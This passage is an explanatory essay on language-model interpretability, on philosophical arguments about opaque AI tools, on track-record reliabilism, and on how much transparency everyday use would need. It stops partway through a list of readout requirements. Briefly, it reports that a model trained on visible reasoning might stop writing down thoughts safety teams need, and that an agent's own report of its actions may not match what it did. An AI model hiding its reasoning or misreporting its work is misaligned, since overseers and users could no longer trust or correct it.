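# Can a language model's internal reasoning be read well enough for everyday reliance on it?

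## How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. People use these assistants to draft letters, check facts, get advice and carry out whole jobs on a computer. Users see the answer but not the calculation behind it, which consists of millions of unlabeled numbers. Even the engineers who trained the model did not choose what those numbers stand for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what models learn and how they arrive at their outputs.

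Can anyone read a language model's internal reasoning accurately enough to see why an assistant gave a particular answer? If so, would that reading be good enough, and available to enough people, to support everyday reliance on assistants?

### One question through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a small transformer by present standards, but Meta published the whole model and its dimensions, so anyone can count its parts. Suppose someone asks it, "What currency do people use in Kyoto?"

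The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama's list has 128,000 entries. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token covers 3.94 characters on average in a sample of English, so this 37-character question should be about nine tokens. The software also adds a few tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins.

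For each token, the model looks up a row of 4,096 numbers in a large table. This row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector (an ordered list of numbers) at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. At this stage, the vector for "Kyoto" depends only on that token, not on the rest of the sentence.

The vectors then go through 32 layers, one after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through a number of heads that work side by side, 32 of them per layer in this model. Take one head at the position of the question mark:

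1. It computes a short vector, the query, from the residual stream at the question mark, and another short vector, the key, from the residual stream at that position and every earlier one.
2. It multiplies the query with each key and converts the results into shares that add up to one. In symbols, the shares are softmax(q · k / √d), where q is the query, k runs over the keys and d is the length of the query.
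3. It takes a further vector, the value, from each position, mixes the values in those shares, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the question mark.

If "Kyoto" gets a large share of a head's attention, the head copies information from that position to the question mark. A head can't use later text, because that text doesn't exist yet when the model is writing.

The other part of the layer, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers into 14,336, applies a function that pushes many of them towards zero, and converts the outcome back into 4,096 numbers, which it again adds to the stream. Each of the 14,336 units in the middle is a neuron. If hₖ stands for the residual stream at all positions after layer k, and h′ₖ for the same stream halfway through the layer, once attention has added its part, then

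hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part, but it does show why transformers are tempting to take apart. Each layer adds its output to what is already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and holds the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

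After layer 32, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another large table, which gives a score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the list. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most probable token or one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Because of this random selection, the same question can get differently worded answers. The software appends the token to the text and runs the loop again with one more position. It keeps the keys and values of the earlier positions in memory, so it doesn't need to recalculate them. When the model produces an end-of-message marker, the loop stops, and the user sees something like "People in Kyoto use the yen."

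### Weights, activations and 65 million numbers

A model's weights are the numbers in its tables, such as the starting rows for the tokens and the numbers that convert a residual stream vector into a query or a key. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion of them. Training adjusted them over some 15 trillion tokens of text so that the model predicted the next token better, and further training then taught it to follow instructions. After that the weights stay fixed, so they are the same for every user and every question.

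An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token while it processes a text. Changing "Kyoto" to "Lima" in the text changes the activations from that position on, but not the weights. In a mechanical calculator, the weights would correspond to the gearing and the activations to the positions of the wheels partway through a sum.

Because Llama is open, a researcher can record all of it. Nothing is secret. Consider what the recording contains for an answer of 500 tokens, which is roughly 2,000 characters of English. The model computes 4,096 numbers per token after each of 32 layers, so the residual stream alone leaves

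4,096 × 32 × 500 = 65,536,000 values.

Reading these residual stream values aloud at one per second would take a little over two years. The count excludes the tokens of the question and the neurons inside the feed-forward networks, which add another 229 million values for the same answer. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the same family, has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token, so its residual stream would produce about a billion values for an answer of the same length.

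The quantity of numbers is only part of the difficulty, since a computer can search a billion of them quickly if it has something to search for. The numbers are also unlabeled. A researcher might see that the 2,011th number after layer 17 was 0.37 at the word "Kyoto", and know exactly which multiplications produced it, but still have no idea what it contributes. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, where every instruction is visible but nothing explains its purpose.

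For the residual stream the problem goes deeper still. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space in which these vectors live, rotate every table of weights that interacts with it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Every number in the recording would be different, and every answer would be the same. So the individual entries in the list have no special standing. If they mean anything, they mean it in combination. (The users of most commercial assistants do not get even the raw numbers.)

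### Concepts as directions

Much of the field assumes that models represent concepts as directions. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of all the numbers, such as a bit more of the third and a lot less of the ninetieth. In the classic illustration, which uses vectors for single words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain what it means for "gender" and "royalty" to correspond to directions.

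Directions are convenient because simple arithmetic is enough to measure and change them. Suppose that a model has a direction for Japan, a vector φ of length one. To find how strongly an activation h contains it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. In two dimensions, with φ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 4), the sum is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. To put more of Japan into the activation, add a multiple of φ to it. On this view an entire activation is approximately a weighted sum,

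h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α is its strength in the text at hand. Most of the α's are zero or close to it, because most concepts have nothing to do with any given sentence. Researchers use the word feature for a direction that stands for one recognisable concept, and also for a unit that does the same job in a decomposition of the activation.

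It is unsettled how far this picture holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which linear features are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version that claims this only for some. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions. It also points out that a model may work with a coherent, reusable unit of information for which people have no word, which matters to anyone hoping to read the model in plain English.

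### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Neurons are distinct units in a way that the entries of the residual stream are not, because the feed-forward network applies its function to each neuron separately, and rotating them would change the model's behaviour. Some neurons seem to represent a single concept, but others don't, which makes the model harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

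The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a model might have only one number to record two concepts, "this is a recipe" and "this is a court ruling". It can use positive values for recipes and negative values for rulings. A later step can recover the recipe signal by ignoring everything below zero, and another can recover the ruling signal by ignoring everything above zero. The scheme fails only on the rare text that is both, because the two signals cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a method with such a cut-off recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear method misses at least half of the variation in each.

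Only 4,096 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be at nearly right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues propose that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent features. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also appears to be slightly present. The network can tolerate this if most features are absent most of the time. Because many directions lie partly along a single neuron's axis, unrelated concepts can each raise that neuron's value.

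A neuron can also respond to several concepts without crowding. For example, two neurons have room for two concepts, whose directions might be (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere, but the first neuron still responds to both concepts because the directions do not line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of directions and their recovery, rather than inferring it from neurons that respond to several concepts.

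Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that superposition explains the well-known examples of neurons with apparently unrelated functions. In an essay he labels a working hypothesis, he argues that these functions mostly developed from one original function. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise caution against assuming that every description in terms of neurons is uninterpretable. If the features do overlap, researchers must separate them before they can read anything, using a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. If Cammarata is right, they can often read the neurons directly.

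### Reasoning within a pass and across written tokens

The Kyoto question takes two steps, from Kyoto to Japan and from Japan to the yen. A model could take both in a single pass through its layers. An early layer might add a vector for Japan at the position of "Kyoto", an attention head might copy it to the end of the question, and a later layer might turn it into a high score for "yen". If the assistant replied with only that word, the user couldn't tell from the reply that the model had used Japan as an intermediate step.

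It could also write "Kyoto is in Japan, so people there use the yen." Now "Japan" is a token in the text, and every later pass can use it. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, works the same way, often at much greater length.

Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 20 computed there. A late layer's result can get back to the first layer only if the model writes it down as a token and starts the next pass from it. A calculation with more successive steps than 32 layers can hold therefore has to pass intermediate results through the text, as people use paper for long division.

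The text is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning, because attention also carries activations forward from earlier positions. A model can therefore use something it worked out several tokens ago and never wrote down. Anyone who wants to follow the reasoning behind a long answer has to trace both the text and these activations over hundreds of passes. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced one specific token, and that summarising a computation spread over many tokens remains hard.

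### What it means to read an activation correctly

A readout is any human-readable output that a method produces from activations, such as a word list, a score or a sentence. Suppose a method takes the activation at the end of the Kyoto question, halfway up the layers, and produces the word "Japan". Japan is a plausible intermediate step, so the readout suggests that the model went from Kyoto to Japan to the yen, but it doesn't prove it.

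The model may not have used "Japan" to reach the answer. Its training text presumably contains plenty of travel advice that mentions Kyoto and yen together, so it could have learned that pairing directly. "Japan" would then be present in the activation without contributing to the answer. An explanation or a readout is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and a plausible one can be unfaithful. If the assistant itself writes "Kyoto is in Japan, so people there use the yen", that explanation can be unfaithful too.

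To tell the cases apart, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change an activation and check whether the output changes as their reading of it predicts. Here they could subtract the direction for Japan, add one for Mexico, and let the remaining layers run. If the answer changes to "peso", the result supports the reading. If the answer is still "yen", the model either didn't use that direction or had another way to reach the same word. Even if the answer changes, the direction may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

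## The case that assistants are opaque cognitive tools

Someone who asks an assistant about the currency in Kyoto can't subtract the direction for Japan and see what happens. They read the answer and decide whether to act on it. Philosophers of technology have built an argument on this situation, and its core fits in four lines:

1. People use assistants to do cognitive work, such as finding facts, summarising documents and drafting text.
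2. They rely on the results.
3. They can't inspect the process that produced a particular result.
4. So they can't tell from the process when a result deserves their reliance.

Line 4, the conclusion, follows from line 3 alone, and lines 1 and 2 explain why it matters. The conclusion leaves open whether people are right to rely on assistants. They might have good reasons of another kind, such as a long run of correct answers, and the serious disagreement is about whether they do.

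### Cognitive work and reliance on it

Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, classify language models as cognitive artifacts, which are objects or structures that help someone perform a cognitive task, such as remembering, calculating or finding a route. Online calendars, search engines and navigation systems are examples. Assistants clearly fit this definition too, which is enough to support line 1.

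Assistants do more of the work than older tools. A word processor stores text and corrects spelling, but the person chooses the sentences. An assistant can write a whole essay from a one-line request. Heersmink and colleagues describe this as a shift of computational agency from the person to the artifact. The shift matters for opacity because a person who only requested a paragraph doesn't know why a claim is in it, as its writer usually would. Assistants also have an unusual range. A phone needs many programs to do many jobs, but a single language model can translate, write code, answer history questions and judge the mood of a review.

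Line 2 is an empirical claim, and Heersmink and colleagues support it mostly by describing what it is like to use a chatbot. The chatbot writes in the first person, pauses before replying and answers follow-up questions. Users therefore tend to treat it as what the philosopher Don Ihde called a quasi-other, more than an object but less than an animal or a person, and some trust it more as a result.

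Whatever they feel about it, almost anyone who finds an assistant useful relies on it somewhere, because redoing every task to check it would save no work. The exceptions are tasks that take much less work to check than to do. It takes a second to see whether a suggested word fits a crossword, and a programmer can run suggested code against a set of tests. A summary of a long report is harder to check, because the only sure way to find out what it omitted is to read the report.

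### Two meanings of "transparent"

A carpenter driving a nail focuses on the nail, not the hammer. Philosophers who follow Martin Heidegger call the hammer transparent in use, because the carpenter in effect sees through it to the task. Andy Clark extended the idea to information technology in 2003. He defined a transparent technology as one that fits its user's life and abilities so well that it becomes "almost invisible in use" (quoted in Smart, Andrada and Clowes, 2022, *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*). An opaque technology keeps tripping the user up, so it remains the focus of attention.

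ChatGPT is very transparent by Clark's definition, which concerns how easily a tool drops out of its user's attention. We can call this felt transparency. But people also call a system transparent if they can see its inner workings well enough to understand how it arrived at a result. ChatGPT is opaque in this second sense, which we can call process transparency.

Heersmink and colleagues divide process transparency into two parts. Data transparency means knowing and having access to the training data. Algorithmic transparency means being able to explain why the algorithm produced a particular output. In 2023 they examined ChatGPT and Bard, the Google assistant that later became Gemini, and found that neither had either kind of transparency. Bard, for example, produced a decent summary of a book by Clark and attributed it partly to online articles and essays. When Heersmink asked which ones,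 Bard replied that it couldn't help with that.

Felt transparency normally ends when a tool fails, as when the head of a hammer comes loose and the carpenter looks at the hammer. With an assistant, this happens only if the user recognises the failure. In March 2023 Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815. Leonardo died in 1519, so anyone who knew roughly when he lived would have noticed the error. Bard cited a 2012 MIT Press book by J. Sutton and P. Levy that doesn't exist. John Sutton and Neil Levy are real philosophers who have written on the book's supposed subject, so a student could believe a reference that a specialist would recognise as false. Google and OpenAI have since replaced these models, and a few errors from 2023 don't show how often current assistants fail, but they do show how a failure can leave felt transparency intact.

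Fluent prose can also mislead users about whether to believe an assistant. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that people may generally believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it, since an intelligible statement suggests a rational source. Others think people first need positive reasons to believe a statement, such as evidence that the speaker is competent. Heersmink and colleagues don't take sides, because they think users go wrong on either view. Assistants produce intelligible text whether or not it is true, and a user looking for positive reasons can easily mistake a confident, articulate style for one.

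### Whether ease of use makes a tool part of the mind

People rely on their own memory without first inspecting how it works. If an assistant could become part of a person's mind, as memory is, the demand to see inside it might seem misplaced.

The idea that tools can become parts of minds comes from Clark and David Chalmers, who published *The Extended Mind* in 1998. They imagine Otto, who has a failing memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Inga simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list the features of the case that make this plausible:

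- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were less sure that the last feature was necessary. Philosophers now call such conditions "trust and glue", where "trust" means automatic acceptance and "glue" means constant, easy availability.

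An assistant on a phone can meet the first three conditions for a devoted user. It usually fails the last because its answers are new to the user, whereas Otto wrote his own entries. More importantly, the conditions concern how someone uses a resource, not whether its contents are true. A notebook full of wrong addresses could meet all four. So even if an assistant counted as part of someone's mind, that person would still need a reason to think it accurate.

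Clark has at times treated felt transparency as a sign that a tool has become part of the mind, and Michael Wheeler has made it a necessary condition. Smart and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. They see no reason why parts of a cognitive mechanism should need a special test, since mechanics can establish that a piston is part of an engine without asking how anything feels. They also see no reason why Otto's notebook should lose its role if he behaved exactly as before but had no conscious experience. Biologists and philosophers also discuss extended cognition in spiders and slime moulds, whose experience, if they have any, is inaccessible to us.

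Wheeler accepts that on his view a mind shrinks whenever a tool breaks and the user notices. Smart and colleagues think this reverses cause and effect. If someone's pen breaks during a long multiplication, it stops being part of the calculation because it no longer writes, and it feels different as a result. The argument about Otto's experience will persuade mainly those who already think that mental states depend on what they do. But the pen example works without that assumption, and it is enough to show that a smooth experience of using a tool is poor evidence about the tool's role.

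Scrutinizing a tool can also make it harder to use with ease. Clark has suggested that the more Otto thinks about whether his notebook is reliable, the less it resembles memory, which people don't normally check. Andrada, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, disagrees. In her view, memory stores information selectively and retrieves it when context calls for it, and a person can be aware of its reliability while it does so. Heersmink and colleagues expect a similar conflict in practice, because reminders to be careful interrupt the conversation that makes a chatbot pleasant to use.

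### What inspecting the process would involve

Philosophers of science had worked out what it means for a computation to be uninspectable before chatbots became common. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

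Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, distinguish two ways a process can be opaque to a person. The person may lack access to its steps, or may have access but be unable to survey them, which means checking every one in a finite time. Both the number of steps and how much time is reasonable depend on who is checking. A programmer who understands a processor's basic circuits can treat each circuit as a single step, and so account for every step of a program that prints "hello world". The same program is opaque to most people who run it.

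By this standard, a researcher who has recorded all of Llama's activations can access the steps but can't survey them, while the user of a closed assistant can't do either.

Humphreys's definition, taken literally, makes nearly everything opaque, because failing to know one relevant element of a process is enough to make it opaque. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and Beisbart measures the degree by how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. This suggests a milder version of line 3, that the process is very hard for users to inspect, which leaves room for partial success in inspecting it.

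Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the input. Creel illustrates run transparency with balloon-borne telescopes, in which cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data. Such a fault is hard to find by studying the algorithm or the code.

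Anyone can read the code that runs Llama's layers, and a researcher can record a run. Llama mainly lacks functional transparency. Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms. Engineers wrote the one that guides training, and they understand it. Training then produced another, the procedure by which the finished model turns a question into an answer, and reading the code doesn't reveal that procedure.

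Creel also argues that a person can have one kind of transparency without the others, and that one kind may be enough for a particular goal. Ordinary users sometimes get some run transparency. If an assistant searches the web and links to the pages it found, the user can open them, and Heersmink and colleagues recommend that chatbots point to their sources for this reason. The links don't show what the model did with the pages, but that hardly matters when the question is about a museum's opening hours.

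### Withheld, illegible and too long

Creel sets aside opacity caused by concealment or a lack of expertise, and considers only what baffles skilled people who build or use a system. Users of a commercial product face all three kinds at once. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif distinguishes opacity as a property of a system from opacity as the situation of the person dealing with it. An assistant's provider withholds material from its users, which is a fact about their situation. The material is also illegible, even to the provider, and a complete account of it would be too long to follow.

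**Withheld material.** Providers of closed assistants withhold the activations and often some or all of the chain of thought. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, traces the withholding of the chain of thought to OpenAI's release of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. At launch, OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Developers using the programming interface (API) didn't get even the summary, though they paid for every reasoning token.

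The post gives two motives. OpenAI feared that rivals would use the full reasoning to train cheaper models. It also feared that showing the reasoning would create pressure to train the model to make it look acceptable, and that the model might then stop writing down thoughts a safety team would want to see. The second motive is a good reason to leave the chain of thought unedited, but only people who are allowed to read it benefit from that.

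DeepSeek, by contrast, showed users the entire chain of thought of its R1 model, which proved popular. According to the post, in June 2025 Anthropic also showed the full reasoning, while OpenAI provided a summary after a verification process, and outsiders had no tools for checking a summary against the full text. Companies can change these policies with any release, so what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini display today may be different. Even the full text may not accurately describe what the model did.

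Open-weight models such as Llama remove most of this obstacle, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them and see their activations and any chain of thought they write. For closed models, as the post notes, only the developer can apply tools that analyse the internals. But publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data or explain how it works. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in *New Media & Society*, criticises equating being able to see a system with knowing how it works.

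Providers have access to their models' activations but still can't read most of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes this in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that when a generative system summarises a financial document, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses certain words over others. He reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Amodei has a motive to stress the need for interpretability, since his company invests in it and he wrote the essay to promote it, but he has no obvious motive to exaggerate his company's ignorance of its own product.

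This obstacle affects even users who would never want to look inside a model. Most people can't explain how a thermometer works, but somebody can, and that person can vouch for it. Heersmink and colleagues, borrowing a term from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, call the absence of such a person an epistemic responsibility gap. Experts can check whether a particular answer is correct and warn about the conditions in which models tend to fail, but nobody can vouch for everything an assistant produces.

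**Excessive length.** Suppose researchers could correctly label everything in the activations. Llama's 500-token answer took 32 layers at each of 500 positions. If only ten features mattered at each layer and position, a complete account would contain 160,000 labels. Reading one label per second would take more than 44 hours, compared with about two minutes for the answer itself. Creel makes the same point about long computations in general, saying that checking each step by hand could take more than a lifetime. She adds that someone who finished might still not understand how the steps worked together or how much each had contributed.

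A usable account therefore has to be a summary, and someone or something has to decide what to leave out. Neither disclosure nor better labels can solve that problem.

### The case for relying on a track record

An opponent of the opacity argument can accept all four of its lines of argument and reply that people have never needed to examine a process to decide whether to rely on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Few people could explain a pocket calculator's circuits, and patients follow the advice of surgeons whose reasoning they couldn't assess. Even people's own thinking is opaque to them. In each case, reliance seems reasonable because experience has shown that it works.

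Durán and Formanek develop this thought into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and remains at your disposal, tomorrow's cup will probably be good as well. In the version for computers, S is a person, p is a statement about a simulation's results and m is the simulation:

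if S believes p because of m, and m is reliable, then S's belief in p is justified.

This doesn't require S to survey the steps of m. Goldman's theory doesn't require S to show that m is reliable either, but Durán and Formanek think scientists owe each other reasons for calling a method reliable. They name four sources of such reasons, some stronger than others. The next question is how well each fits an assistant.

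The first source, verification and validation, covers two checks. Validation compares a program's results with measurements of the world. For an assistant, the equivalent is a test on questions with known answers. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model it is based on. Verification has no clear equivalent for factual questions, because nobody has written down a mathematical model of correct answers.

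Robustness analysis checks whether several differently built models give the same result. Users can imitate it by asking two assistants the same question. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but if both models were trained on the same web pages, they may share a mistake. Durán and Formanek's remaining sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful use and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

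Reliabilists also argue against putting too much hope in process transparency, because seeing how a system works doesn't by itself give anyone grounds to believe its results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes a defence of computational reliabilism which holds that transparency can at best contribute to trust. Insisting on transparency can also do harm. Creel reports that doctors often distrust and don't use computer systems that give no explanation for their diagnoses, even where such systems have reduced errors.

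### Where the record runs out

A track record justifies relying on a tool only to the extent that the next use resembles earlier ones. Each aspirin tablet contains the same compound, and a calculator adds the same way every time. An assistant's tasks vary widely, though, and its provider can replace the model without changing the product's name or interface.

An assistant's overall accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy on a particular subject. Suppose it answers 900 questions on well-known subjects and gets 99 percent right, then answers 100 on obscure subjects and gets 80 percent right. Its overall score is (891 + 80) / 1,000, or 97.1 percent. A user who knows only that figure will expect about one error in 34 answers, but the rate for obscure subjects is one in five. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Heersmink and colleagues cite critics who argue that models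 are likely to be reliable mainly on subjects that their training data cover amply. Users generally can't see what the data cover, so they can't tell which group a question belongs to.

Users also can't judge an assistant's reliability just by tracking how often it has been right. A coffee drinker tastes every cup, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject often never learns that the answer was wrong, and so counts the error as a success.

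Variation between versions weakens the comparison with the espresso machine, because Goldman's conclusion depends on the same machine remaining available. In March 2023, ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1815. In July it gave Heersmink 1502, which is close to the usual date. He and his colleagues suggest that it had learned from users' feedback, but the change could also have been chance, since assistants pick their words partly at random. They also report that ChatGPT answered 1802 in March, so it gave two different wrong dates within a month. A user couldn't have told whether the July answer was better because the model had improved or just by chance.

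Human experts are a closer comparison than aspirin because, like assistants, they handle varied questions. Goldman suggested that lay people can judge experts by the quality of their arguments and by their agreement with other experts, standing in the field, track record and interests. Heersmink and colleagues argue that several of these tests are hard to apply to a language model. Its biases depend partly on training data that the user can't examine, and even specialists can't explain why it gave a specific response.

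Rare errors pose a related problem for reliabilists. Humphreys argued that a single outrageous mistake can be enough reason to withdraw trust from an algorithm, even if it hardly changes the error rate. For example, a face-recognition system that has always named the right suspect might one day name an innocent person. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) responds by proposing conditions for keeping or withdrawing trust. One involves running the algorithm again in similar circumstances. If the identical error recurs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck and is probably systematic.

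This is sensible advice for users of assistants, who can easily ask twice, but it has a limit. ChatGPT gave two different wrong dates for the Mona Lisa, and together they still don't look like a random lapse in an otherwise reliable source.

Durán's other main proposal is to tie a judgement of reliability to particular conditions. Face recognition that worked well before the COVID-19 pandemic could fail when people began wearing masks, because its designers hadn't allowed for covered faces. The earlier record was still accurate, but it no longer applied. By the same logic, an assistant's record should state the kind of task and the version of the model. Independent testers could compile such records without looking at the model's activations. Variation between tasks and versions is therefore compatible with reliabilism, but it means that a user's general impression of an assistant is a poor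 substitute for the evidence that reliabilism requires.

Even a good track record shows only how often an assistant is right. If an assistant summarises contracts correctly 98 times out of 100, a tenant can't tell from that figure whether the summary of their own lease is wrong. Information about how the assistant produced the summary might help them tell, such as whether it based the sentence about notice periods on clause 14 or on the usual terms of leases.

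Durán describes a case in which information of this kind would have helped. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user and shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Anyone who saw which prescriptions triggered the flag could have spotted the mistake, while a lower overall error rate wouldn't have helped her.

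A method for reading a model's internal process would need its own track record. Durán and Formanek require that whatever is used to justify trust in a computation be reliable itself, and a method that converts activations into words is another computation that can go wrong. Suppose a readout traced an assistant's sentence about notice periods to clause 14 of a lease, and such readouts were wrong one time in three. A tenant who trusted the readout could be worse off than one who had no readout and read the clause.

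## How much transparency everyday reliance would require

How much transparency people need from an assistant depends on what they ask it to do and how hard the result is to check. A tenant who asks it to summarise a lease has more need to know how it produced the summary than someone who asks it to fix the commas in a letter, where any mistake is easy to see.

### What people ask assistants to do

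OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Outsiders can't verify the figure, and it may count people with several accounts more than once. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 44 percent of US adults said in February 2026 that they use ChatGPT, up from 34 percent a year earlier, though the wording of the question changed in between.

To find out what these people want, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so that no person had to read them. Several members of the team work for OpenAI, which has since released newer figures under the name Signals. These come from a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July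 2024*, went through the files and reports these shares for September 2026:

- practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions: 28.1 percent
- writing: 21.4 percent
- images and other media: 8.8 percent
- programming, mathematics and data analysis: 4.6 percent

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that 20.2 percent of messages were requests for information, including facts, products and recipes. About a third of messages concerned work.

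The shares are approximate. Chatterji and colleagues put information seeking at 24 percent by mid-2025, while Signals puts it at 18.3 percent for June of that year, and OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that its figures probably underrepresent business and technical uses, because they leave out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex.

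### What a check costs

Rewriting is the easiest case. Someone who asks for a politer version of their own email knows what they meant to say, so they can check the new version by reading it. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to work on text the user supplied. If that still holds, such requests make up about 14 percent of all messages. Not all of them are easy to check, though, because they include summaries and translations, and someone who doesn't read Finnish can't tell whether a Finnish translation is accurate.

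Questions vary more in how easily a user can check the answer. Chatterji and colleagues separate seeking information, where the answer should be the same for everyone, from practical guidance, where it depends on who is asking. A runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times can check the reply on the organisers' website in a minute. If she asks for a workout plan that suits her goals and fitness, no website has the right answer, and she would need a coach to check the plan. Practical guidance is the larger category. In the 2025 data, over a third of it was tutoring or teaching, and students have trouble noticing mistakes in a subject they are still learning.

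Some health answers are easier to check than others. The packaging of a common painkiller gives the maximum daily dose. Checking whether the painkiller is safe for someone with kidney disease who takes three other medicines means asking a pharmacist or a doctor. That takes more effort, and a mistake can do far more harm.

People also give assistants work they aren't trained to judge. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of more than 800,000 work messages from users in the United States. The researchers excluded general tasks such as writing emails, and 43.5 percent of the remaining messages concerned the work of an occupation other than the user's. A shop owner who asks an assistant to review a contract, for example, can't check the review as a lawyer could. The study didn't measure the quality of the results or whether an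 expert looked at them.

Tasks are hardest to check when they are delegated to an agent, an assistant that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as opening web pages, editing files and sending messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to cancel the subscriptions they no longer use, and it takes 60 actions. The user can read the agent's closing report, but the same model wrote it. A full check means going through all 60 actions, and by then the agent may have cancelled the wrong subscription. In September 2026 OpenAI announced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities. Users of these agents may never receive a finished result that they can decide whether to check.

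### Six requirements for a readout

A readout is worth having only if people can learn something from it that they couldn't learn more easily another way. For everyday use, it would have to meet six requirements, and each needs a test that a method could fail.

1. Faithfulness: the readout reports what actually produced the output. The test is an intervention, like the swap of Japan for Mexico in the Kyoto example. The method fails if the output changes as the readout predicts no more often than it would after a random change of the same size.
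2. Coverage: the method works on ordinary prompts, not just on examples its inventors chose. The test is to draw a random sample of real messages, in all the languages and on all the subjects that people use, and count how many get a readout that passes the other tests. A method that works on one message in four fails for most users.
3. Calibration: the confidence attached to a readout matches how often it is right. Researchers can collect all the cases where a method gave a 70 percent chance of error and count the errors. If only 30 percent of those answers were wrong, the method is badly calibrated.
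4. Comprehensibility: the people who receive the readout draw the right conclusions from it. The test is an experiment in which some users see answers with the readout and others see the same answers without it. If the first group is no better at deciding which answers to accept, the readout has failed, however clear it looks to an engineer.
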